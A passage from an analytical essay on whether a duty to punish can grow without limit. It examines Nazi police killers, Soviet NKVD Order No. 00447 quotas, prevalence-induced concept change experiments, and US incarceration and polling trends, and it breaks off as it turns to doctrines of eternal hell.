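Browning doubts that most of the men were acting on a principle, though the SS tried to give them one. Officers were supposed to hold weekly ideological sessions, and the men received pamphlets about race. But few of the roughly two hundred issues of the police circular contained much about Jews, and the pamphlets on race ended with appeals to have more German children. Browning gives more weight to conformity. A man who stepped out would look weak and leave his comrades to do the shooting. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?* quotes him as saying that the men had absorbed a sense of German superiority but were "most certainly" not prepared for the task of killing Jews.

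This matters less to premise 4 than one might expect, because a leader who believes in a duty to punish can use men who don't, provided they care about their careers or what their friends think. But it does mean that the supply of willing men depends on a particular kind of organization, and that most of these policemen aren't evidence for premise 5, that many people believe in such a duty.

Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argues that most of the men must have thought the killing right, because they could have refused and few did. He attributes this belief to a form of antisemitism, widespread in Germany, that called for the elimination of the Jews. He also stresses that the killers beat and humiliated their victims when no order required it, which is hard to explain if they were only reluctant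 conformists. Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier debated the two accounts at a symposium in Washington (*The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*, 1996).

If Goldhagen is right, premise 5 is much stronger, because large numbers of ordinary people believed that mass murder was justified. Premise 4 would be somewhat weaker, because the same men were both convinced and cruel, which would make the torturer and the official one person.

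The strongest evidence against him is that many of the men said they had disobeyed standing orders during the ghetto clearances when nobody was watching, and had not shot infants or people trying to hide. Men who believed in the killing had no reason to shirk it in private. But they said this to investigators after the war. German law made hatred and cruelty relevant to a charge of murder, as the Poehls case shows, so a former policeman had good reason to describe himself as reluctant. Both historians face this problem, though the refusals are better supported than the private acts of mercy because comrades witnessed them.

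Browning's account doesn't fully separate cruelty from duty either. He says killing became easier with repetition and the eager men grew more eager, much as the opponent-process model of sadism predicts. He describes Lieutenant Gnade as the battalion's most sadistic killer, "a man who took pleasure in his work". In December 1942, two months after Bender's guidance, Gnade's superiors rewarded him with a book for his efforts in ideological training.

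Cruelty in the Nazi system was not confined to men like Gnade. Concentration camp guards routinely beat and starved prisoners. In the transcript of 21 November 1945 at PHDN, the Nuremberg prosecution cites an order from Himmler to the commanders of 14 camps that only German prisoners might beat other German prisoners. The order regulated beatings without forbidding them. The prosecution also cites orders to frighten arrested people's families by leaving them without news. The state inflicted suffering on purpose, under written orders, but objected to cruelty it had not authorized.

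### Defence and desert

Most of the Nazi justifications for the murders appealed to self-defence against what the Jews would supposedly do, rather than retribution for what they had supposedly done. The police pamphlets described a struggle for survival between races, in which Germany would perish unless the Jews disappeared. At Posen Himmler claimed that any Jews left alive would now be sabotaging the war effort. There was also some talk of guilt. Hitler blamed the Jews for the war and prophesied that it would destroy them, and one police circular described them as perfect criminals.

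The murder of children shows the difference clearly, because an infant has done nothing to be punished for. On 6 October 1943, in a second speech at Posen, Himmler told regional Nazi leaders that he had not felt justified in killing the men and letting their children grow up to take revenge. His reason for killing the children was that they might later avenge the fathers he had killed, so he did not need to claim that they deserved to die.

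That reasoning has no equivalent of *d*, the finite amount of punishment each offender deserves. A ruler who kills from fear has to keep killing until the danger is past, and each killing may add to the danger by giving someone a motive for revenge. Players who retaliated in the fining games faced a similar spiral, but they waited for a new offence each time.

In one respect, duty was as persistent as premise 3 predicts. The National WWII Museum notes that the extermination continued as Germany was losing the war. After prisoners revolted at the Sobibór death camp in October 1943, Himmler had tens of thousands more Jews in Poland shot. The Einsatzgruppen judgment, in the text at Famous Trials, lists old motives for murder, such as jealousy, revenge, lust and desire for another man's property, and contrasts them with its own case, in which 23 defendants were accused of killing over a million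 people. Orders from a state with an army and a railway could account for killing on that scale, but the defendants' personal appetites could not.

The Nazis' supposed duty to kill Jews would nevertheless have ended once no Jews remained within reach. Because the regime defined Jews by ancestry, it could find more only by conquering more territory or redrawing the racial laws. A state that defines its enemies by loyalty can find them anywhere, as the Soviet police did under their arrest quotas in 1937.

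## Soviet Order No. 00447 and the growing number of offenders

On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov (or Yezhov), head of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, issued the secret Order No. 00447, which set how many people each region was to shoot and how many it was to send to labour camps. Stalin soon approved it. Orton (2023) explains in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* that the order vastly expanded the Great Terror, a period of purges, torture and executions that had begun the year before.

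The order offers a test of whether a campaign of punishment runs out of people to punish. In theory, retribution ends when *N* offenders have each suffered the deserved amount, *d*. Ezhov's order set both the number of offenders and their penalties, and the NKVD planned to finish in four months, starting on 5 August 1937. The campaign should therefore have ended in early December, but it continued until November 1938.

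### Categories and quotas

On 2 July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had blamed sabotage and other "anti-Soviet" crimes on former kulaks and criminals who had returned from exile. Kulaks were peasants whom the party regarded as rich. The state had taken their farms and deported many of them a few years earlier, when it forced peasants into collective farms. Lityński, in *Jedna kartka z grubej księgi Wielkiego Terroru*, describes the 1937 campaign as a second mass repression of the kulaks. Regional party and police chiefs had five days to tell Moscow how many people they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison.

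Many of these people had gone home because their terms had expired. By the ordinary rules of retribution, the state had fulfilled its duty to punish them. The Politburo treated their return as a reason to punish them again. A letter-writer whom C. S. Lewis answered similarly objected that offenders left prison at the end of their sentences.

Ezhov's *Operational Order* (1937) named three kinds of target: former kulaks, criminals, and active "anti-Soviet elements", a term that covered priests, former members of rival parties and men who had fought against the Bolsheviks in the civil war. The police had to sort all of them by how hostile they seemed, then shoot the "most hostile" and send the less active to camps or prisons for eight to ten years.

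Boards of three officials, called troikas, passed the sentences. According to doc.surf's *NKVD Order No. 00447*, the regional NKVD chief chaired each troika, usually alongside the regional prosecutor and the local party secretary, and the NKVD kept the times and places of executions secret. The troikas worked from police files and held no trial. Kant had relied on a public court to limit punishment, but under the order, the official responsible for the arrests also presided over the sentencing, in private.

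The quotas below come from Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*.

| Where the quota applied | Executions | Camp or prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 47,450 | 142,150 |
| Ukraine | 8,000 | 20,800 |
| Kazakhstan | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Other republics | 8,000 | 25,050 |
| NKVD labour camps | 10,000 | none |
| Total | 75,950 | 193,000 |

The 10,000 people executed in the labour camps were already serving sentences. A fixed term protected neither them nor the kulaks who had come home.

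Quotas are hard to reconcile with the idea that people should be punished as they deserve. Proportionate punishment depends on what each person did, but Ezhov set the number of guilty people before any troika had opened a file. Suppose a region has a quota of 1,000 executions and its police can find only 600 people who fit their own description of the most hostile. The regional chief must either report a shortfall or shoot 400 people he would otherwise have sent to a camp.

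### How far the campaign exceeded its plan

Regional chiefs could not exceed their quotas on their own authority, but they kept asking Moscow for higher ones, and Moscow kept agreeing. The Bukovsky Archive's *31 January 1938, Pb 5748* (2017) reproduces a Politburo decision that required every troika outside a list of named regions to finish by 15 February 1938 and stay within its quota. The campaign continued for nine months after that deadline.

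The table compares the plan with the final figures from Dmitriev Affair. The number of camp and prison terms is the total number of sentences minus the executions.

| | Plan, July 1937 | Result, November 1938 | Result divided by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 75,950 | 387,000 | 5.1 |
| Camp or prison terms | 193,000 | 380,000 | 2.0 |
| All sentences | 268,950 | 767,000 | 2.9 |
| Share executed | 28% | 50% | |

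So *N* almost tripled, and the average *d* rose too. If the troikas had kept to the planned share of executions, they would have shot about 217,000 of the 767,000 people they sentenced. Instead, they shot 170,000 more. The essay on ideological fanaticism speculated that a purity spiral could bring in more targets and harsher penalties together. Both happened here, whether or not the officials were competing to prove their purity.

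The campaign grew mostly by continuing past its planned end rather than by speeding up. The plan allowed for about 67,000 sentences a month, but the troikas averaged about 48,000 a month over sixteen months. Executions rose from a planned 19,000 a month to an average of 24,000.

The Soviet state had been able to shoot several hundred thousand people from the start. The number rose between July 1937 and November 1938 because Moscow gave permission, not because the state had become three times as powerful. The figures therefore show how weak a self-imposed limit can be, which is slightly different from showing that moralized punishment can grow with the punisher's power (premise 6).

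Order No. 00447 was only one of several campaigns. Ezhov ordered an operation against Germans on 25 July and one against Poles on 11 August. The Polish order, as translated in operacja-polska.pl's *The "Polish Operation" of the NKVD*, also divided people into those to be shot and those to be imprisoned, but regional officials sent lists of names to Moscow for signature. Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017), an interview with the historian Sergey Bondarenko, gives totals of at least 1.7 million arrests and more than 700,000 executions for all the campaigns of 1937 and 1938. A little over half of those executions would have taken place under Order No. 00447.

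### Fear, confessions and a wider definition of guilt

A regional chief had little to gain by reporting that he had run out of enemies. His superiors might conclude that he was lazy or protecting someone, and the NKVD arrested its own officers too. If the neighbouring region had doubled its figures, a modest total could look like a lack of vigilance. Arresting an innocent person was far less risky because, as a review at Eesti.ca notes, the police faced no legal or judicial limits. An official who cared only about his own safety would therefore have asked for a higher quota.

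None of this requires anyone to hate kulaks or enjoy shooting them, so the case supports premise 4, that people can delegate the duty to others who need feel nothing. It is much weaker evidence for premise 5, that many people believe in such a duty, because NKVD officers, like the German policemen who shot Jews at Józefów, could take part for the sake of their careers. The SS at least claimed to consider a man's motives when he had killed without orders, whereas the NKVD's quotas counted only how many people an officer had sentenced.

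The Hoover Institution describes NKVD buildings full of screams, the sound of beatings and the clacking of typewriters. Interrogators wanted signed confessions and the names of accomplices, so the confessions supplied more people they could arrest and beat in turn.

A simple model shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose that the police begin with *A* arrests and that each arrest leads, on average, to *R* more. If *R* is less than 1, the final number of arrests is

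*F* = *A* / (1 − *R*).

With 1,000 initial arrests, *F* is 2,000 if *R* is 0.5, and 5,000 if *R* is 0.8. If *R* reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and arrests continue until nobody is left to arrest or somebody stops the police. The real campaign was less automatic, because quotas limited how many people a troika could sentence. But an official who wanted a higher quota could point to a growing list of suspects as proof that he needed one.

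Under these conditions, punishing people no longer leaves fewer people to punish. An interrogator needed only a name, whereas the players who fined each other back and forth had real offences to punish.

The definition of guilt also widened. Further orders extended the Terror to whole nationalities the regime called "counterrevolutionary", and another campaign targeted the wives of arrested men. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two ways a concept can expand, which *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* illustrates with bullying. The word once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children. It spread horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as bullying between adults at work, and vertically to milder cases, such as a single unintended act.

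Adding Poles and wives to the enemies of the state was a horizontal expansion. It came from written orders and did not require anyone to misjudge anything. Vertical expansion could occur inside a single office, when an investigator started to see an enemy in a grumbling peasant he would once have ignored. This kind is harder to find in police records, because the file would describe the peasant as an enemy whether or not he would have counted as one before.

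### Durkheim's saints and Levari's blue dots

The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that even a nearly perfect society would find people to punish. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he imagined a society of saints in an exemplary monastery. They would commit no ordinary crimes, but faults that seem trivial to everyone else would cause as much scandal among them as crimes do outside. If the saints had the power to judge and punish, they would treat those faults as crimes. Durkheim reasoned that feelings strong enough to stop everyone from committing serious wrongs would also make people more sensitive to slight ones.

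If Durkheim was right, *N* never falls to zero, so a duty to punish never ends for lack of people to punish. His thought experiment doesn't explain why punishment would grow, though, and the total could even shrink if *d* became very small. A monk who is late for prayers, for example, may cause a scandal but receive only extra prayers.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested something similar in seven studies with 342 Harvard students in total, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the simplest study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared alone for half a second, and the students pressed a key to say whether it was blue. For about half the students, the computer drew 50% of the dots from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps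 to 40%, 28% and 16%, and stayed at 6% from the 351st dot onwards.

The researchers compared each student's answers to the first 200 dots and the last 200. When blue dots had stayed common, students judged the same shades the same way both times. When blue dots had become rare, students called some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue, mainly ambiguous ones from the middle of the range.

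The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the share of blue dots fell suddenly from 50% to 6%. In another study, they told some students to keep their answers consistent, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the shift, while adding the money reduced it but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

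Judgments about people shifted in the same way. Researchers showed 800 computer-generated faces to 48 students and asked whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to see a threat in faces they would earlier have judged harmless.

In the study closest to moral judgment, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. A separate group had rated how ethical each proposal was. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. When the researchers reduced that share to about 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

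The size of the effect matters more to the argument than its existence. Among the last 200 dots in the simplest study, about 12 came from the blue half of the range and 188 from the purple half. To give as many "blue" answers as there had been blue dots at the start, about 100, a student would have had to call 88 of the 188 purple dots blue, or 47% of them. The shift was mostly among ambiguous dots, so the number of "blue" answers very probably fell, though by less than the number of blue dots did.

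Levari and colleagues similarly describe the effect as hiding the extent of a decline. In a campaign of punishment, it could keep officials busy after most of the original offenders had gone, but it could not by itself have raised the number of executions from the planned 76,000 to 387,000.

### Feedback, replications and rival explanations

People do not always widen a category as its members become rarer. Radiologists miss more tumours when tumours are rare, and people in simulated baggage searches miss more guns when guns are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated why people judging the coloured dots had instead widened the category. Their online volunteers judged dots while the share from the blue half of the colour range dropped from 50% to 10%. In one part of the experiment, the volunteers found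 out after each answer whether they were right, and in another they did not.

Without feedback, the 51 volunteers in the analysis, like the Harvard students, called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and try to compensate, while those with feedback notice that many of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, had the same result with feedback. Volunteers who began without feedback widened the category, but those who had already done a round with feedback did not.

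This finding matters for courts. When an appeal frees an innocent man, the judge learns that he raised a false alarm, and a judge who sees this happen often may become more careful. A troika sentenced people from their files, often to death, and nobody told it when it was wrong. "Anti-Soviet element" was also a vague label. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports that the widening effect is robust when a category has no clear standard and people neither receive feedback nor know how common its members are. Overall, the paper calls the effect "more inconsistent and weaker" than the tendency to miss rare things.

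Attempts to replicate the original findings have had mixed results. The conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications with colours. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that invites researchers to repeat the work, a commenter says he reproduced the first study's results from the original data, but his student did not find the effect in new online participants. Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, could not replicate a version in which young women judged whether bodies were overweight. The group does not regard this as strong evidence against the effect, because participants saw few bodies of the ambiguous sizes where a shift was most likely.

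Researchers also disagree about what causes the shift. In range-frequency theory, people judge each thing by its place among the others they have seen recently, so a purplish dot looks bluer in a run of very purple ones. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite a later experiment by Levari in support of this theory. When he extended the rare category to include more extreme examples, the shift shrank or disappeared. On another account, the last few dots and the last few answers influence each new answer, even when blue dots stay equally common throughout.

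Range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge by comparison, fits the Terror awkwardly. Between 1936 and 1938 the Soviet public heard about show trials in which former party leaders confessed to spying and murder plots. These extreme cases should have made a grumbling peasant look harmless. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that social expectations may determine where the effect appears, and note that nobody has systematically tested whether it differs between people's own group and outsiders. The Soviet regime had already taught its officials to fear kulaks, so the result might have been different from that of an experiment with dots.

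The students widened the category even though they had no quota to fill and nothing to fear. NKVD officers had quotas and reason to be afraid, which may be enough to explain what they did. The experiments make it plausible that an honest official would also go on finding enemies, but the history of the Terror can't confirm this, because few of its officials were free to report that they had found none.

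### The halt and the purpose of the campaign

On 17 November 1938 the Soviet government and the party's Central Committee banned mass arrests and abolished the troikas. Ezhov lost his post the same month and was shot in 1940. Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, treats him as a scapegoat.

The campaign ended when officials obeyed their superiors' order to stop. There is no sign that the officials had lost the wish to make arrests, inflicted a deserved amount of punishment, or run out of people to accuse, which are the three endings the argument would lead one to expect. Punishment that depends on orders can end as soon as the orders change, however vague the offence and however many names the interrogators have collected.

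This weakens premise 6. The Soviet Union was far more powerful after the Second World War than in 1937, but it never again executed its citizens at the same rate. However, Stalin had approved the campaign and could have let it continue, so the people the NKVD might have arrested next owed their safety to his decision to stop it. Repression also continued. According to Eesti.ca, historians in Moscow believe that the decree that stopped the mass operations also institutionalized state terror in a form that proved much harder to remove.

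Historians still argue about how the campaign began and what it was for. J. Arch Getty has emphasized pressure from regional party chiefs, who worried about the influence of returning kulaks and priests. *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015), a review of this debate, objects to some of the newer arguments that play down central control. Oleg Khlevniuk thinks that Stalin wanted to eliminate a potential "fifth column" of people who might help an enemy in the war he expected. On that view, victims' past offences mattered to the NKVD mainly as a guide to what they might do.

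The order's wording could fit either punishment or prevention. It has a section on "means of punishment", and it chose many of its targets for what they had once been or done. But it also declared that the state must put an end to their subversive work once and for all. Lityński describes a second repression of the kulaks, which suggests that the order continued an older class war in which punishing people for their past was hard to separate from stopping them from becoming a threat later.

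If the Terror was meant to prevent future crimes, it is poor evidence about retribution because, like the SS's murder of children, it wasn't aimed at a deserved amount of punishment. If it was meant to punish past guilt, it counts more strongly against the idea that desert limits punishment, because the state had already punished many of these people and released them.

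## Prison sentences in the United States since the 1970s

In the United States, thousands of legislators, prosecutors and judges decide how harshly to punish, and many of them answer to voters, whereas Stalin could halt a campaign of mass arrests with one decree. Government statisticians have published counts of American prisoners since 1926, and pollsters have asked about punishment for almost as long. These records bear on premise 5, that many people believe in a duty to punish and institutions approve of it, and on premise 6, that punishment can grow with the punisher's power.

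### The rise and fall of the prison population

In 1972 American prisons held 93 people for every 100,000 residents, according to Rush PR News' *The Numbers Behind America's Incarceration Surge* (2026), which draws on a law firm's compilation. The rate then rose almost continuously for more than three decades to a peak of just over 500 around 2008, and few countries have imprisoned so large a share of their people for so long.

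The imprisonment rate has since fallen by more than a quarter. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) gives the latest official rates for people serving more than a year: 479 in 2013, 355 in 2022 and 360 in 2023. The 2023 rate was still nearly four times the 1972 level. Local jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short terms, had 658,700 inmates in mid-2024, 12% fewer than ten years earlier (Zeng, 2026, *Jail Inmates in 2024*).

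The number of prisoners in the United States fell by about 372,000 between 2013 and 2021, and much of the fall came from the coronavirus pandemic. The number had fallen by 147,000, or 9%, by 2019, and it fell by another 209,000 in 2020 alone, when states admitted fewer people and released some early. It rose by 2% in each of the two years after 2021. Davis Vanguard's *US Incarceration Rates Rise Again, Erasing Pandemic Decline* (2026) reports the view of the Prison Policy Initiative, a campaigning research group, that the decline was temporary and no lasting reform lay behind it. That claim is too strong, because the number was already falling before the pandemic.

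These totals leave out immigration detention, which grew by about 25,200 people, or 58%, between 2025 and 2026, according to Davis Vanguard's *Rapid Expansion of Immigration Detention Reshapes US Carceral System* (2026). The law treats this detention as civil, not as punishment, so it is poor evidence about retribution. But it shows that a state can confine more people while its prison population stays about the same.

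### How sentences lengthened

The size of a prison population depends on how many people enter and how long they stay. When both are steady,

*P* = *a* × *s*,

where *P* is the number of prisoners, *a* is the number admitted each year and *s* is the average stay in years. In 2023 American prisons admitted about 472,000 people and held 1.21 million with sentences of more than a year, which implies an average stay of about 2.6 years. Someone who stays for forty years therefore adds as much to the population as about fifteen average prisoners.

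From the 1970s onwards, legislators lengthened prison sentences, partly through mandatory minimums, which set the shortest sentence a judge may give, whatever the circumstances. A 1986 federal law required at least five years for selling five grams of crack cocaine. Congress also abolished parole for new federal offenders, so no board could release them early for good progress, and some states did the same. According to Rush PR News, average federal drug sentences more than tripled between 1986 and 2005.

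Three-strikes laws raised the penalty for repeat offenders. Under California's 1994 law, a person with two serious or violent convictions faced 25 years to life for almost any third felony. States also imposed life without parole more often, which keeps a prisoner inside until he dies unless a governor or a court intervenes.

The idea of desert influenced sentencing most clearly at the start of this period. In 1976 California replaced open-ended prison terms with fixed ones, and the statute stated that the purpose of imprisonment was punishment. Many supporters of such laws disliked open-ended terms for the reason C. S. Lewis gave, that they left a prisoner at the mercy of experts. But fixed terms let legislators raise sentences at every session, and the principle of proportionality set no upper limit.

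When lawmakers raised sentences, they usually talked about safety. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for Gary Ewing, a Californian with a long record who had stolen three golf clubs. The lead opinion relied on the state's interest in deterring repeat offenders and keeping them off the streets. Few retributivists would say that a man deserves 25 years for stealing three golf clubs, so a standard based on what he deserved would have been more lenient in this case.

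Many of the people who will die in prison were also sentenced under laws of this kind. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that about 56% of those serving life without parole in 2024 had been convicted of homicide, while many of the rest had been sentenced under habitual-offender laws for robbery, burglary or drug crimes. It describes Mark Jones, a former West Point cadet with post-traumatic stress and a drinking problem, who received a life sentence in Florida for an attempted carjacking.

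Release can also create new offences. People on parole or probation must obey rules that don't apply to other people, such as curfews and regular appointments. Rush PR News reports that more than 110,000 people were sent back to prison in 2023 for breaking such rules, which would be nearly a quarter of that year's admissions. The number of offenders, *N*, can therefore grow without anyone committing what other people would call a crime.

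### Whether the public wanted more punishment

Enns (2014), in *The Public's Increasing Punitiveness and Its Influence on Mass Incarceration*, argues that legislators did all this in response to voters. If they had acted on their own initiative, we could infer little from it about how widespread the wish to punish is. Enns measured punitiveness, meaning public support for being tough on crime, and compared it with the incarceration rate over several decades. His measure averages answers to 33 questions that pollsters had asked repeatedly (Good Authority, *Why the United States incarcerates so many people (in one graph)*, 2015).

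Enns found a correlation of 0.82 between public punitiveness and the yearly change in the incarceration rate (quoted in Appel, 2014, *The Key To Emptying Prison Cells*). The correlation remained after he controlled for crime, illegal drug use, inequality and the strength of the Republican Party. Enns (LSE, 2014) admits that the result may surprise criminologists, who have long doubted that public opinion had much to do with mass incarceration.

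In his book *Incarceration Nation*, Enns also finds that presidential speeches and congressional hearings about crime followed changes in public punitiveness. Memos from Richard Nixon's 1968 campaign suggest that Nixon took up crime because polls showed that voters were worried about it.

Because Enns compares the level of punitiveness with the *change* in incarceration, his result has an odd consequence. Suppose that punitiveness runs from 0 to 100 and that each year the incarceration rate changes by

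Δ*I* = *p* − 50,

where *p* is that year's punitiveness. A public that stays at 65 adds 15 prisoners per 100,000 every year, or 300 in twenty years, without becoming any more punitive. If *p* drops to 55, prisons still grow, only more slowly, and they start to shrink when it falls below 50. The numbers are invented, but the pattern would explain why imprisonment kept rising until about 2008 although opinion had been softening since the 1990s. It also suggests that a constant wish to punish can produce a growing amount of punishment, which is what the argument about duty fears.

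Enns's evidence linking public opinion to imprisonment has weaknesses. Two slow-moving series can correlate strongly without one causing the other, and the controls may have missed whatever drove both. Jones and Lewis re-examined the analysis in *Punitiveness and Mass Incarceration* (2016) and noted that Enns used national surveys to represent public opinion. States hold about 88% of American prisoners, and a national average can't show whether the states with the most punitive voters built the most prisons.

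### Falling crime and softer opinions

Gallup has asked Americans six times since 1992 whether the criminal justice system is too tough, not tough enough or about right. The table shows the share who answered "not tough enough" alongside the shares who thought crime had risen over the past year in the country and in their own area.

| Year | Not tough enough | Crime rising nationally | Crime rising locally |
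|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 83% | 89% | 54% |
| 2000 | 70% | 47% | 34% |
| 2003 | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| 2016 | 45% | 70% | 45% |
| 2020 | 41% | 78% | 38% |
| 2023 | 58% | 77% | 55% |

The share of people who wanted more toughness halved between 1992 and 2020. Gallup points out that crime was falling over the same period. If the wish to punish could never be sated, as is true of a duty under premise 3, it is hard to see why fewer crimes would have made people think the penalty for each was severe enough.

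The answers could have changed even if people's wishes hadn't. The question compares the system with what the respondent would like, so someone who always thought a robber deserved ten years would have said "not tough enough" when robbers served five and "about right" when they served ten. That would be closer to discharge than to a change in what they wanted. But Americans also softened on questions about particular penalties. Gallup's *Americans Prefer Tempered Crime-Fighting Methods* reports that support for treating violent offenders aged 14 to 17 as adults fell from 65% in 2000 to 41% in 2025. Support for the death penalty for murder fell from 80% in 1994 to 52% in 2025. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that it fell again to 49% in October 2026, the first reading below half since 1971.

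The last of those drops may mean little. It is within the poll's margin of error, and the interviews began just after a woman in Tennessee had survived two lethal injections, according to a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (*ΗΠΑ*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026), which surveys people mostly online, found 66% in favour of the death penalty in July 2026, up from 60% in 2021. People express more support online than by telephone, which explains the gap between the two polls but not the rise in Pew's figure.

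Public opinion became more punitive again between 2020 and 2023, when the share of U.S. adults who wanted a tougher criminal justice system rose by 17 points. *Gallup Poll shows 58% of U.S. adults think criminal justice system isn't* (Lorenz, 2023) reports that this share reached 75% among Republicans and 42% among Democrats. Perceived local crime also rose by 17 points, so it fits the shift much better than perceived national crime, which hardly changed and can't explain it. Murders had jumped in 2020, and the Council on Criminal Justice finds that perceptions of crime tend to follow large changes in homicide, though not the overall crime rate.

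Fear of crime explains this recent episode better than it explains the whole series. Between 2000 and 2016, more people came to think crime was rising, nationally and locally, yet far fewer wanted a tougher system. The 2020 reading may also have been unusually low because Gallup took it a few months after a policeman murdered George Floyd and millions protested.

Californian voters have both eased and toughened criminal sentences. In 2012 they restricted the three-strikes law, so that in most cases the third crime also had to be serious or violent. In 2024 they raised the penalties for repeated theft and some drug crimes. Both measures were called Proposition 36, and each won more than two-thirds of the vote.

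People's beliefs about crime depend partly on who is in power. *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026) shows that the share of Republicans who thought crime was rising fell from 90% in 2024, under a Democratic president, to 35% in 2026, under a Republican one. Among Democrats, it rose from 29% to 45%. Crime was in fact falling. The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds* cites FBI figures that put the murder rate in 2025 at 4.1 per 100,000, equal to the lowest on record. If fear makes people want harsher punishment, a politician can sustain that wish by keeping them afraid, even when there are fewer offenders to punish.

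### Cost

Prisons are expensive, and legislators have sometimes decided that more punishment wasn't worth the money. Texas increased its prison population by 130% between 1990 and 1995. In 2007, its officials forecast that the state would need about 17,000 more prison places within five years. The Republican-controlled legislature chose instead to spend about $241 million on treatment and alternatives to prison, and other conservative states copied the idea.

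This counts against premise 6, because Texas could have afforded the prisons. The legislators only had to prefer spending the money on something else, much as a player in a fining game might leave a cheat unpunished to save his own points. They could do this without believing that offenders deserved less punishment. The Prison Policy Initiative estimates that mass incarceration costs about $445 billion a year nationally, including what prisoners' families pay.

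However, cost is a weak limit on punishment. It works only while punishment stays expensive, and frightened voters may stop caring about the expense. In 2023, Texas added 9,633 prisoners, more than any other state.

### Life sentences

The number of people serving life sentences rose from 34,000 in 1984 to almost 162,000 by 2017, according to Mother Jones (2017). The total prison population was by then in decline, but the number serving life hardly fell.

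The most recent national count, *A Matter of Life* (2025) by the advocacy group the Sentencing Project, finds that one prisoner in six was serving life in 2024. NCJA gives the total as 194,803, which includes 41,398 people serving "virtual life" sentences of fifty years or more (Spokesman-Recorder, 2025). Earlier figures left these sentences out, which is why the total appears to have risen steeply since 2017. Without them, the 2024 total is about 153,000, or 5% lower than in 2017. The whole prison population fell by about 16% between 2017 and 2023.

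The harshest part of the total did grow. In 2024 a record 56,245 people were serving life without parole, 68% more than in 2003.

Counts of this kind change slowly. A man who received a life sentence in 1995 at the age of 25 was 54 in 2024, and he may be in prison because of what voters wanted when he was young. Even if judges stopped imposing life sentences tomorrow, the total would take decades to fall. The total is therefore weaker evidence of present opinion. But the number serving life without parole grows only when more people enter that group than leave it through death, clemency or a successful appeal, and it grew in more than half of the states in the four years before the count.

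Some of the people newly serving life without parole had been sentenced to death. Ta Nea reports that in November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commuted 548 death sentences to life without parole, which would add about 1% to the number of people serving that sentence nationally. Ashley Nellis, who studies life sentences for the Sentencing Project, told the Marshall Project that the decline of the death penalty doesn't by itself explain the growth in life without parole.

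### Desert and fear in the same sentence

A life sentence can come from the belief that a murderer deserves to lose his freedom for good, the fear that he will kill again, or a prosecutor's wish to be re-elected, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. One way to tell these motives apart is to look at old prisoners. Nearly two-fifths of the people serving life are 55 or older, and people of that age commit few violent crimes. If the state held them only out of fear, its reason would weaken every year, whereas growing old doesn't reduce the punishment a person deserves for a past crime.

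The continued imprisonment of these old prisoners is therefore some evidence that people can still think someone deserves punishment after they stop fearing him. Officials may also keep them in prison out of caution. A governor who frees an old man takes the blame if the man kills someone, but risks very little by leaving him in prison. Soviet police chiefs also found it safer to punish, though their version of the choice was far more brutal.

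Surveys can separate the motives more directly. In April 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 64% of Americans thought the death penalty was morally justified for crimes such as murder, and 63% thought it did not deter serious crime. At least 27% held both views, since the figures add up to 127%. Some of them may want executions to prevent murderers from killing again. Even so, this is good support for premise 5, because tens of millions of people approve of the most severe legal punishment without believing that it deters others.

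American prison sentences since the 1970s are weaker support for premise 6. The American economy has roughly quadrupled since 1972, and the state could now imprison far more people than it did in 2008, but it imprisons fewer. Public belief in desert didn't disappear during those years, but other things changed, including the crime rate, the budget and how frightened people were.

Lifespan also limits how much prison time a person can serve, whatever sentence American law allows. A man sentenced to 200 years at age forty will serve no more time than if he had been sentenced to seventy years, because he will die before completing either sentence.

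## Eternal hell as doctrine and in a survey of six countries

Death ends even the longest American prison sentence, but in traditional Christian and Muslim teaching, the damned in hell never die, so their punishment need not end. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a Quran verse in which God replaces their skin whenever it burns away, so that they keep feeling the fire.

This teaching bears on premise 3, that a duty to punish has no point of fullness. If *d*, the suffering an offender deserves, is infinite, the duty to punish even one offender never ends. Several of the most careful Christian thinkers argued from proportionality that *d* is infinite.

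### Offences against an infinite being

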